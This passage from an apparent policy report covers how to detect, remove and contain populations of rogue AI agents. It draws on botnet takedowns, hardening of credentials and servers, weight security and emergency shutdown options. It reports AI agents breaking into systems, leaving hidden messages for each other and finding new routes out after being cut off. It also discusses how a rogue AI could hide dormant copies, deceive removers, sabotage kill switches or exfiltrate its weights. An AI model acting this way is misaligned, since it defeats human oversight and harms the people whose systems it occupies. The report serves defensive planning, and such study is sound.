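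The FBI didn't fix the flaws or look for other malware, so the same group or another could break in again if the owner had not installed Microsoft's update. TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* notes that the FBI acted without informing the owners or getting their consent, although it tried to notify them afterwards. A court order let it clean machines whose owners had failed to act, but those owners may also have been the least likely to make the remaining repairs, which only they could do.

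### KV-botnet and the question of lasting success

The operation against KV-botnet, the Chinese network of hijacked routers, came closest of these cases to lasting success. Most of the routers were so old that their makers no longer issued security updates. The FBI deleted the malware and blocked the routers from contacting the botnet, but restarting a router undid this protection.

The operators fought back almost immediately. Black Lotus Labs' *KV-botnet* reports that they contacted more than 3,000 devices between 8 and 11 December 2023, including about a third of all the NetGear ProSAFE devices on the internet. Of these, 630 had contact with the operators' server on more than one day. Black Lotus Labs treats this as a reinfection rate of about 21%, although repeated contact does not prove that every device was infected again. The operators also had a backup server running by about 5 December,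 a day before the FBI obtained its first warrant.

Lumen blocked traffic to the control servers in December and to their replacements in January. Black Lotus Labs found no new control servers that month. In 2026, Black Lotus Labs' *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation* still described the main part of KV-botnet as largely defunct.

The removal probably lasted partly because the defenders kept working after it. Lumen watched for replacement servers and blocked them, and publicity made a network built for secret work less useful. The malware also existed only in the routers' memory, so restarting a router removed it. The main part of the botnet was small, with an average of just over 100 newly exploited devices a month, and its operators may have decided to use other methods. The removal did not stop the hackers who used the botnet, known as Volt Typhoon.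 SecurityWeek reports that they were exploiting a previously unknown flaw in internet companies' servers by August 2024.

JDY, the part of KV-botnet that its operators used to scan for targets, also recovered. It had shrunk from about 1,500 devices to 650, apparently because the operators concentrated on saving the main part. By June 2026 it had more than 1,500 again, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese state-linked botnet has grown to 1,500 hacked routers*. SecurityWeek reports that in September 2024 the security firm SecurityScorecard announced a Volt Typhoon resurgence. The firm named the cluster JDYFJ, so it may have seen JDY rather than a return of the main part. That would make its account compatible with Lumen's.

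The main part did not return even though the weak routers were still there, so removal does not always fail without permanent repair. The case also shows that a removal may need a lot of continuing work and favourable circumstances when the weakness remains.

### Removals that left other intruders or open entry points

In January 2024, the FBI acted against another router network, used by Unit 26165 of Russian military intelligence. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet* reports that the operation neutralized hundreds of routers. According to LevelBlue Labs' *Ngioweb Remains Active 7 Years Later*, Trend Micro investigated several infected systems and found that a pharmacy spam gang and the operators of the Ngioweb malware were also using them. Removing only the Russian unit's access would have left the other two groups in place.

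The same unit also exploited thousands of TP-Link routers worldwide, starting in 2024 or earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*. It redirected their internet traffic to steal passwords and other data. In April 2026, the FBI's Operation Masquerade undid the redirection on American routers and closed the unit's original way in. This combined removal with hardening, although owners can reverse the changes and old routers may have other flaws. The operation is too recent to say much about how well the combination lasts.

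Repairing a weakness can help before any removal begins. Kimwolf, the botnet of Android devices that Zhou and Freeman used for comparison, spread through a weakness that let it reach devices inside home networks. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that its spread slowed somewhat after the security firm Synthient disclosed the weakness in January 2026. Police did not disrupt the botnet's infrastructure until March.

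PoeLLM is the campaign that most resembles a rogue population in where it runs. It infects servers running AI services and uses them to mine cryptocurrency and attack others. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* describes how the malware finds its control server by decoding four words in a poem on GitHub. Its operators had changed the words 11 times to move the botnet to new control servers. Lumen blocked all traffic with the known control servers, but when it published its findings, three of the 12 were still active and the campaign was infecting new victims. A fix for the flaw that probably let the malware into many of the infected servers had been available since April.

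Police have also cleaned much larger botnets. The US Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* announced the deletion of malware from a botnet that had infected more than 700,000 computers, and the seizure of about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. Seizing money could also slow rogue agents that pay for their own hardware. The Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* describes how police disrupted a Chinese state-sponsored network of more than 200,000 devices, even though its operators tried to stop them. Police can act on a very large scale when they gain control of a network, but the number of machines they clean doesn't measure how long the effect will last.

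### Checking for survivors

Defenders tend to find surviving agents only where they look. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that after OpenAI's disclosures, outside investigators found ten more websites where OpenAI's agents had left messages for each other, including a teacher's chemistry site and a university's link shortener. OpenAI considers this closer to spam than to hacking, but the messages could help later agents if nobody removes them.

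The scan that missed Anthropic's fourth break-in relied on an AI agent. Anthropic found the missing transcripts while collecting material for METR. An automated search can cover far more records than people could read, but defenders should have someone else test it on known incidents and check which records it left out.

They should also keep checking for long enough to detect a return. A check of Emotet even six months after its takedown would have been too early. A sudden fall in the number of infected machines may also be temporary. After 4 March 2022, the number of Emotet machines visible to Black Lotus Labs dropped to 2,855, but it had climbed back to 6,435 by the time the group published its report on 8 March.

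Several signs suggest that a removal is failing:

| Sign | Likely explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned machines contact the same attackers again | The way in is still open | KV-botnet's routers |
| New control servers or accounts appear soon after a shutdown | The attackers had spares or can replace them quickly | PoeLLM's changing poem |
| Outsiders find activity that defenders did not know about | The search was too narrow | The websites used by OpenAI's agents |
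| Other intruders use the same machines | Removal has left a shared weakness | The routers used by Ngioweb |
| Defenders find fewer agents, but the damage continues | The agents are better hidden or have changed tools | No confirmed case with rogue agents |

Falling detections are particularly easy to misread. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026) counted 14,952 botnet control servers, 30% fewer than before, but the number using Sliver, a program for controlling hacked machines, rose by 58%. Takedowns may have caused the overall fall, or attackers may be using fewer servers for the same work or hiding them better. Network defenders should therefore also track stolen credentials in use, unexplained computing costs and new break-ins.

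### Where malware is a poor guide to AI agents

Many botnets depend on central servers, which police can take over to find infected computers. Investigators got the addresses of about 1.6 million infected computers from Emotet's servers. If rogue AI agents can each work alone, there may be no such list. Police also removed Emotet and the Exchange web shells through the channels the malware used to receive updates or commands. An AI agent might have no such channel, or might check an unexpected instruction before following it.

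Ordinary malware also changes mainly when its operators rewrite it, but the agent that attacked the European telecommunications company adapted during the attack. When security software blocked one method, the agent tried another without instructions from its operator. When the software blocked a tool for carrying hidden traffic, the agent wrote a replacement. A removal tool that looks for one known file or method could therefore become outdated during an attack.

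For similar reasons, a large population of rogue agents would probably recover faster than Emotet, whose operators took nine and a half months to rebuild their infrastructure and infect computers again. It would probably recover more slowly than Bandcampro, whose control server moved in six minutes but had only a handful of machines to reconnect. The agents' speed would probably depend mostly on how quickly they could find new hardware.

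The absence of human operators could make removal harder or easier. Police cannot end the problem by arresting anyone, and agents do not need to sleep or get paid. But if defenders destroyed every agent and every file agents could restart from, there would be no criminal group to rebuild the population. It would return only if someone released new agents or others escaped.

Agents also need much more computing power than a small piece of malware. KV-botnet could run unnoticed in the memory of an old router, but a capable model needs gigabytes of storage and a suitable processor. This gives owners and cloud companies more chances to notice the model, unless the agents use one already running on somebody else's server.

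## Securing the computers, accounts and software that agents exploit

Several botnets recovered after a takedown because nobody had fixed the weaknesses their malware exploited. No defender can fix every weakness at once, so it makes sense to start with those that take the least skill to exploit. An agent with a stolen password can log in, and one that can open a cloud account without an identity check can rent a machine. Exposed processors are almost as easy to use. Breaking in through unpatched software requires a working attack, and stealing a leading developer's model weights is probably hardest.

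Some repairs make successful takeovers rarer, which lowers p in the population model. Others reduce the number of agents that the available hardware can support, which lowers κ. The costs and delays in the table are rough judgments.

| Weakness | Main repair | Who has to act | Main cost or delay | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys and passwords | Replace them, and issue new ones that don't work on other machines | Account holders and the companies that issue keys | Finding every program that uses a key | Rarer takeovers |
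| Cloud accounts without identity checks | Verify customers | Cloud companies, usually because a law requires it | Years of rule-making, loss of privacy | Fewer agents on rented hardware |
| Exposed processors and model servers | Require a login, restrict outgoing connections | Owners, and software makers through default settings | Minutes per server, but much longer to find them all | Rarer takeovers and fewer agents |
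| Unpatched software | Install updates, replace old devices | Owners, once the supplier has a fix | Days to years | Rarer takeovers |
| Poorly guarded model weights | Isolate the weights, limit staff access | Developers, with government help | Slower research | Less capable agents |

### Stolen keys and passwords

Programs usually log in with a key, a string of characters that works like a password, and programmers often publish keys by accident. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked keys, passwords and other secrets on public pages of the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025. Leaks of secrets for AI services rose by 81%. The survey also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP, a standard way of connecting agents to other software. About 9% of these were valid, so a defender with a long list of leaks should first check which ones still work.

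Keys for AI services are especially useful to rogue agents, which can use them to run a model at someone else's expense. Lebanon24 (2026) relays an example from an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. In October 2026, OpenCode told users of its hosted service that a leak had exposed their keys for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. The leak affected 1.4% of users, and some reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Snorre Fagerland estimated that one hacker spent $50 in model fees per break-in, and at that rate $1,700 would pay for 34 break-ins.

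Only the company that issued a key can cancel it, and the account holder who should request this may not know the key has leaked. Attackers can move much faster. Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue* reports that Google observed a presumed attacker plan, build and start a mass credential-theft campaign in under six hours, using an AI chatbot and several agents.

A more lasting repair is to tie each credential to one machine. A chip in the machine holds a secret key that never leaves the chip. When a program logs in, the service sends a random number, the chip signs it, and the service checks the signature. A thief who copies every file on the machine still can't log in from elsewhere. However, an agent may be able to use the chip to sign logins while it controls the machine, so this repair limits how far a break-in spreads but does not undo it.

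Few systems come close to this standard. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, which can issue narrower, expiring credentials. These figures measure how common the weakness is, but not how many takeovers fixing it would prevent.

Companies also can't simply protect agents' accounts the way they protect their staff's. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains that multi-factor login, such as a password followed by a code on a phone, fails for agents because they log in without a person present. It also warns of accounts that stay active after their project has ended. A company can close these easily, but only if it knows about them. Biometric Update's *AI agents are already inside your digital infrastructure* reports a survey in which 82% of organisations had unknown agents on their systems,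 although 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents. A company that sells agent security commissioned the survey, so the figures may be too high.

Narrower permissions reduce the damage when a theft succeeds. Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) reports that Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, wrote that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions, and often fewer. Amazon sells tools for this, but Madelein van der Hout of the research firm Forrester told Observer that nobody has fully solved the problem for companies whose agents run on several clouds.

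In a cloud account, defenders can also plant decoys that no legitimate user has a reason to touch. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) uses them to shorten the investigation once an intruder has working credentials. In the population model, decoys raise the loss rate and leave p largely unchanged. According to the paper, attackers still get most of their credentials by targeting people, for example with fake emails, which storing keys more securely does not prevent.

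### Identity checks for cloud customers

A population of rogue agents that can rent hardware can grow without breaking into anything. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers (Justia, 2024). In March 2025, the AI policy archive AGORA still listed the proposal as not enacted (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*).

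The checks would have affected far more people than just criminals. In *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, the digital rights group CDT supported the aim but objected that American customers would have to prove they were American. Cloud companies would also have had to store foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and the time of every login. CDT argued that some of the disclosures would conflict with US privacy law and possibly with European law.

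A different rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau and certain other countries. Suppliers must ask foreign data centres about their customers. A refusal to answer counts as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that data centres may need to learn who their customers' customers are, which existing contracts may not allow. Some data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

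This rule is not a general identity check, and it would miss most plausible rogue populations. Its threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each, whereas some models can replicate with one or two. Agents could also rent through a company in a country the rule does not cover. The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions its legal basis, because the Commerce Department had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, and Congress has not passed a bill that would extend the department's authority.

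The strongest argument for identity checks may be that they make removal more precise. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. There is much less evidence that checks would keep rogue agents out. The November rule is too new to judge, and agents could take over a verified customer's account or pay someone to open one.

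### Exposed processors and model servers

OpenAI's agents launched their attack on Hugging Face from an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put on the public internet. The customer had designed it to run any code that anyone submitted, and it required no login. ITWeb's *‘Agents find a way’ as AI attacks evolve* reports that Modal advises requiring a login, accepting connections only from approved addresses, and blocking outgoing connections that the application does not need. The owner can make these changes in minutes, but it is harder to find every such server, including those that employees set up without telling anyone. In November 2026 Amazon added a feature that shows customers where AI services are running behind its web firewall.

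Modal says that the intruder stayed inside the customer's own container and affected no other customers. If so, isolation between customers limited the damage even though the customer had left the container open to intruders. This is one case, and Modal has a reputation to protect, but it suggests that a cloud company's defaults can protect people who do not look after their own servers. Ollama does not require a password by default, which leaves such people exposed.

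Securing an exposed server that could run a capable model removes both a way in for rogue agents and a place for them to run. Defenders should therefore start with these servers, which are a small part of the total.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that governments track advanced chips, partly by adding a feature that makes each chip report its location. This could expose smuggled hardware or a hidden cluster, but it would not reveal agents that have hijacked a chip in the data centre where it belongs.

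### Unpatched software and AI tools for defenders

A supplier's fix protects a system only once its owner installs it. In Khaleej Times' *As AI agent use grows in the UAE* (2026), Kent Breaux of the security company Proofpoint said that AI gives attackers a 50-day advantage and lets them find, build and use an attack in 90 seconds. These are a vendor's estimates, and he did not explain how Proofpoint arrived at them.

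Even if the estimate is right, installing fixes faster still helps. Suppose half of the machines still vulnerable are patched every 30 days, so that a machine stays unpatched for 43 days on average. If attackers need ten days to build an attack, the average machine is exposed to it for 34 days. If they need only one day, the exposure rises to 42 days, an increase of about 23% for attackers who are ten times faster. Patching half of the remaining machines every 15 days instead would cut the exposure to about 21 days, even against the faster attackers. Most owners could still patch much faster, while attackers who already need less than a day would gain little from more speed.

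However, the institutions that coordinate patching are under strain. Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* finds that the processes for discovering, disclosing and fixing flaws in cloud services are inadequate, and that cloud companies are not publicly accountable for how they handle these flaws. The US government dissolved the board that had investigated a major break-in at Microsoft, and its main civilian cybersecurity agency has lost staff. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to build security into digital products, but enforcement only begins in 2027.

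AI companies now give some defenders early or less restricted access to models that can find security flaws. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with partners including Amazon, and OpenAI runs the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Both verify users' identities, monitor what they do and can withdraw access. Amazon's security chief says his company already uses AI to detect and respond to threats far faster than people could. The most important evidence would be the number of flaws these programmes have fixed on customers' machines, because a tool that finds flaws faster than owners can install fixes may leave more known flaws unfixed.

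During an attack, a model may refuse to help defenders outside such programmes because their requests look like hacking. Experts at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, call this "guardrail asymmetry" and advise organisations to have a vetted open-weight model ready before an incident. They also warn that AI tools can invent evidence, so investigators should compare reconstructed files with clean copies of the system.

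Access programmes could be more useful if defenders got access to a model before attackers had anything comparable. According to Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposes that developers of models with serious hacking ability confidentially notify a regulator, assess the risk and give different users different levels of access. This works only while the developer controls the model, because attackers can use it too once its weights are public.

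### Model weights

Protecting model weights would not prevent a rogue population from forming, because capable open models already exist. It could prevent the population from running the most capable models, although the hardware those models need would limit their numbers anyway.

Developers can do some of this work alone, such as patching known flaws in their systems, which Hendrycks and colleagues regard as a well-defined technical task. Dealing with disloyal employees is harder, and so is tightening security without slowing research too much. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report that found that, without government help, developers may be unable to prevent states from stealing model weights.

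Protection against outside thieves may not be enough when the model itself could copy out its weights. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, notes that RAND has defined security levels for protecting weights, but that no comparable framework addresses this internal threat. Developers could limit how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the weights take up five terabytes and only 10 gigabytes can leave each day, copying them takes 500 days, which gives the developer a good chance of noticing. The same limit would do little to protect a nine-gigabyte model, which could be copied out in one day.

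The US rule of November 2026 also removed an export control on the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This probably makes little difference to rogue agents, because the government had already said it would not enforce the framework that included the control, and a licence requirement does not physically protect a file.

### Defences built on physical and mathematical limits

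Patching depends on finding flaws before an attacker does, which becomes less likely as attackers become more capable. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND, an American research organisation, propose relying where possible on limits that even a superintelligent system could not evade. They present this as a hypothesis for engineers to test.

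Vermeer and Heitzenrater's method follows ordinary security engineering. A "primitive" is a basic building block that rests on physics or mathematics, such as a calculation that would take too long on any possible computer. Protocols combine primitives into a system, and practices keep it usable for people. A threat model is an exact description of what the attacker can do. Vermeer and Heitzenrater draw their limits from the difficulty of some computations, information theory, and the need to manipulate the physical world to have certain effects.

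In an example of the method, two people, Alice and Bob, exchange messages while an AI named AIvan tries to read them. If AIvan can find keys stored on a networked computer, the defenders move the keys offline. They add shielding that blocks radio signals and switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, if AIvan might invent new physics, they use a one-time pad.

A one-time pad combines each bit m of the message with one bit k of a random key. The encrypted bit is c = m ⊕ k, where ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. For any encrypted text and any possible message of the same length, exactly one key turns that message into that text. If every key is equally likely, someone who reads the encrypted text without the key can learn nothing about the message except its length, however intelligent they are. But the sender and receiver need a truly random key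 as long as everything they send, must exchange it secretly and can never reuse it.

AIvan could still try to persuade somebody to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect persuasion to be uncertain and likely to attract attention, particularly if several people must approve an action or if each holds only part of a secret. If AIvan has a 20% chance of persuading any one person, it has a 0.8% chance of persuading all three people whose approval it needs. If any three out of five can approve, so that the system still works when somebody is on holiday, the chance rises to 5.8%. Both figures assume the people decide independently, but a convincing forged order from their superior might fool them all.

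The aim is to force an attacker away from methods that reliably work and towards ones that often fail or expose it. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of exposing the attacker, which otherwise tries again. Its chance of succeeding before it is exposed is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.30), or about 14%. However, the approach depends on defenders sharing what they detect, because an attacker that can try this separately against 20 organisations has about a 95% chance of getting into at least one, unless the first to notice warns the others.

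It also protects only what the limit covers. A one-time pad makes a message unreadable on its way to Bob, but an agent on Bob's computer can read the message once it is displayed in plain text. An air gap, the complete separation of a computer from any network, also seems to rest on physics, but Takashita points out that attackers have already crossed one with removable media.

Gruetzemacher extends the proposal to AI systems that have escaped control. In one of his examples, robots stop working unless they regularly receive cryptographic permission from infrastructure under human control, with hardware that software cannot override. He recommends that experts list every assumption that human control depends on and then secure each one, though he doesn't know which organisation could manage this. For his examples, he also assumes that systems secure today would resist a superintelligent attacker,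 which critics of hardening would dispute.

### Whether hardening can keep pace with capability

Some practitioners think ordinary security is enough if people apply it. Aleksandar Valjarevic, head of the security company HelpAG, told Khaleej Times that agents going rogue "should not be happening" when organisations have basic controls in place. Many of the weaknesses in recent incidents were basic, including public passwords and an application that ran anyone's code. Fixing them would also protect people from human criminals, so doing so is worthwhile even if no rogue population ever forms.

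The opposing view is that capable agents will always find another weakness. Gadi Evron, who advises the Cloud Security Alliance, told ITWeb that there is always neglected software for agents to use. He and Mondaq's *Autonomous Hacking* also cite the previously unknown flaws in the Hugging Face attack, which installing every available update would not have closed. The patching calculation does not help with such flaws either, because it only counts time from when a fix exists.

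Evron concludes that organisations should put controls inside their agents and monitor the agents' decisions. *Agent Authenticator* treats running safeguards inside the agent as a failure in itself, because anything that subverts the agent can subvert them too. Internal controls may well help a company supervise its own agents, but they do nothing against rogue agents, which run on other people's machines without such controls.

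Hardening is also difficult because old devices often can't be patched. Most of the routers in KV-botnet no longer received updates, so their owners could secure them only by replacing them. A government or internet provider could pay for replacements or disconnect the devices, but owners whose routers still work have little reason to cooperate. Agents would mainly use such devices to hide where an attack comes from, so leaving them unrepaired mostly makes the agents harder to remove.

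Securing most providers but not all does much more to limit the number of rogue agents than to protect a particular target. Suppose 20 cloud companies could each host 400 rogue agents. If 19 of them keep the agents out, the total capacity falls from 8,000 to 400. But if 20 suppliers all have administrator access to the same hospital, securing 19 of them does little to protect it, because an agent can still get in through the last one.

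Hardening does not stop agents already inside. An agent that controls an administrator's computer can read a new password as the administrator types it. Even so, replacing credentials can disrupt dormant agents elsewhere. Gruetzemacher imagines a rogue system that splits its weights across many household devices and leaves a program to reassemble them once the news suggests that defenders have relaxed. The program cannot collect the pieces if the owners have replaced the credentials it relies on and it has no other way into the devices.

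The disagreement is over whether each additional repair makes attacks harder by more than better models make them easier. The sceptics have a strong case on patching, since one undiscovered flaw can be enough for an attacker and new software keeps adding flaws. Their case is weaker for repairs that remove access altogether, such as closing an unused account or disconnecting a server that doesn't need the internet. A better model can't use access that no longer exists, although it may find an indirect route to the same result.

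Defenders also don't need to stop every attack to stop a population of agents from growing, and removing agents helps. The claim that hardening cannot keep pace is therefore more convincing for a hospital that has to keep out every intruder than for the internet as a whole. If capability grows quickly enough, hardening may only delay the population's growth, but that still gives defenders more time to find the agents that are already running.

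### Measuring whether exposure has fallen

The number of repairs a defender has made is a poor measure of how many ways in are left. Takashita recommends checking which paths exist instead of which ones agents have used so far. He tested two checks on his own trading application after planting eight holes in it. A check that traced every route through the program's code found all eight, while the existing check, which searched for forbidden strings, found two. In a separate count of one coding agent's tools, removing every tool named for a given effect failed to prevent five of ten effects, because the agent could still achieve them with typed commands.

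Defenders can also miss connections that are open only some of the time. Takashita simulated a network in which the links between two halves were live for only one step in 14. A defender who watched a single step and blocked the links that appeared kept the halves apart in 8% of trials. Watching seven steps raised this to 55%, and only watching all 14 worked every time. A maintenance connection that opens once a fortnight would be similarly easy to miss. The effect is smaller on the real internet, where two years of monthly snapshots showed a gap of only about 1.6 times, after allowing for growth. Defenders should therefore scan repeatedly and look for closed connections that their settings would allow to open.

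Several measurements together give a better picture than one:

| Measurement | What an improvement suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked keys that still work, and the time to cancel them | Agents have fewer logins to use | Keys may leak in places that nobody searches |
| Time needed to list every credential that an agent can use | Defenders can cut off an agent faster | The list may omit unknown agents |
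| Open servers that could run a capable model | Agents have fewer places to run | Owners may have hidden a server without securing it |
| Machines still unpatched 30 days after a fix | Known flaws stay open for less time | It ignores devices that will never get a fix |
| Cost of a successful break-in during a test | Takeovers have become harder | The testers may be less capable than real attackers |

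The BeyondTrust article proposes testing readiness by measuring how long it takes to list an agent's credentials. In October 2026, three US agencies published a voluntary guide to incidents involving an organisation's own agents. It recommends logs that agents cannot alter and that include refused actions, which would help show whether a repair is stopping anyone. Van der Hout adds that customers who buy their computers, agents and security tools from one cloud company need an independent way to test the controls.

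A break-in test should separate the effect of hardening from the effect of better models. Suppose last year's model broke into the old system in 40% of attempts, while this year's model breaks into the hardened system in 30% and a copy of the old system in 70%. Hardening has cut this year's break-in rate by 40 percentage points, but comparing the two years shows a drop of only 10 because the newer model is better at breaking in. A defender who keeps a copy of the old system could repeat this test with each new model to see whether hardening is still offsetting the models' improvement.

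## Emergency shutdowns and the resilience to survive them

If rogue agents were running in dozens of countries and starting new copies faster than anyone could find the old ones, taking down accounts and servers one at a time would no longer be enough. A government could try to attack the agents everywhere at once, or switch off the networks and power they use. People use the same networks and power, so how far the government could go depends largely on how well people can manage without them.

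### Attacking a rogue AI everywhere at once

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three options. He assumed that a rogue AI had spread around the world, or soon would, and that it posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He looked for options that could have global reach and that the United States might be able to carry out quickly on its own. He expects smaller measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, to be better when defenders can identify specific targets.

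The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead exploding far above the ground creates a brief, very strong electric field below it, which induces high voltages in wires and circuits. At its peak of about 50,000 volts per metre, the field would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal walls would reduce this to about 50 volts, and large data centres may be at least partly shielded in this way. The pulse might therefore damage the power grid while leaving many of the agents' computers working.

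Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Damaged communications and power would also make it harder for the survivors to fight any remaining agents. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option.

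Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but it is hard to do. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach. If the largest network operators all withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these operators are outside the United States, and monitoring systems might automatically reverse the change.

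The United States has more influence over the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that operate its root servers are headquartered there. But many other servers store copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after the root servers were shut down. An agent that had already stored the numerical addresses wouldn't need the names.

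Physically disconnecting the internet would be more thorough, but there are, by one count, more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would still connect some agents. The disruption would also affect banks, emergency services, traffic control and the systems that run power and water plants. No form of internet shutdown would destroy the agents, and people would have to coordinate the search for them without the internet.

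Vermeer's third option is to send specialised AI against the rogue AI. One version, which he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, is "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Vermeer compares this to releasing an invasive pest into an ecosystem that another invader is taking over. The risk is that the digital vermin would remain after the rogue AI was gone. A built-in kill switch would reduce that risk, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

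The other version is a "hunter/killer" AI that would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It might need as much independence as its target to compete, which would make it hard to control. Data-centre owners could give it far more computing power than the rogue AI could steal, which would be a clear advantage. Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, though highly speculative. He doubts that any existing technical option would be reliable against a rogue AI that had already spread worldwide, and recommends preventing that situation and planning with other countries beforehand.

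### Matching the shutdown to the emergency

Countries that had planned together could use many local and national shutdowns instead of one global measure. Gruetzemacher sets out a framework for choosing between them. He peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper and builds on it, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The framework covers catastrophic cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Governments need a response plan for cases where regaining control is extremely costly but possible. Where it is impossible, a plan is useless, and the only option is to make that situation less likely in advance.

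Gruetzemacher also distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control. It is accidental if it results from the way systems interact or from people's dependence on them, such as when trading programs react to each other too quickly for anyone to intervene. It is adversarial if an AI system deliberately works against human control. He then sorts containment into three classes by how much infrastructure it affects:

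| Class | Extent | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most about one data centre | Automatic kill switches, required human approval | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Shutting down networks and cloud regions, denying access to computing power |
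| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and industrial production |

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors have a similar rapid shutdown. Against an adversary, officials should instead escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

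A rogue AI population is closest to what Gruetzemacher calls a swarm, a group of modestly capable agents that replicate across cloud servers and household devices. He classes this as adversarial. Class 1 measures may not be enough against it, because they assume the agents depend on infrastructure the authorities can reach. Closing data centres would remove the hardware that runs the most capable models, but it would leave agents running on television boxes in people's homes.

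During an incident, it may be hard to tell whether a loss of control is accidental or adversarial. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have developed their message boards because their training rewarded cooperation, which looks accidental. But when OpenAI took the package store offline and then restored it, much like resetting a circuit breaker, the agents soon found a new way out, as an adversary would. Treating a case as adversarial would be safer until there is good evidence that it isn't. Gruetzemacher accepts that the categories overlap and leaves how to tell them apart in practice to later work.

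He also wants circuit breakers to disconnect systems by default if the breaker fails. This would stop an AI from staying connected by sabotaging the breaker. But an attacker could also sabotage the breaker to cause an outage, so a hospital would need a way to keep working after an unnecessary disconnection.

### Why agents must be neutralized before the network returns

Unlike an animal population that goes without food for too long, rogue agents can survive a long shutdown, because switching off a computer does not delete the files on it. In the population model, a network shutdown lowers the chance that agents can add others while it lasts, but it has less effect on agents already in place. Those that rely on a model running elsewhere would stop working, but those with a model on their own machine could continue until somebody cut the power. Either kind could resume once the network and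 power came back.

Gruetzemacher therefore treats neutralization as a separate step between containment and the lifting of restrictions. He warns that adversarial agents may leave dormant copies behind or deceive the people trying to remove them. Computers returning to service should start in a restricted "safe mode" for checks. He would use Vermeer's hunter/killer AI at this stage, because it would be too slow to contain an emergency. The surest method is to leave the agents disconnected indefinitely or replace the infected hardware, though he doubts anyone would do this unless the harm was already close to existential.

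Neutralization could take much longer than containment. If teams clean 10% of the remaining infected machines each day, they need about 44 days to clean 99% of the original total. At 20% a day, they need about 21 days. Meanwhile, the harm from the shutdown and the pressure to end it early would both grow. Restoring services in stages would help. Gruetzemacher suggests, for example, that power could return while networks stay disconnected, so that people regain heat and light but the agents cannot spread.

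### How resilience makes removal affordable

Gruetzemacher proposes that officials use a class of containment only once the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the containment would do. Better preparation for a shutdown reduces its damage, so it lowers this threshold. Habitat restoration that helps society survive a shutdown therefore also makes removal more feasible.

This matters most when officials are unsure whether the threat is real. Let P be the probability that it is, H the harm the agents would do, s the chance that a shutdown would prevent that harm, and C the harm the shutdown itself would cause. The shutdown is worth ordering if PsH is greater than C, or equivalently if:

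P > C / (sH)

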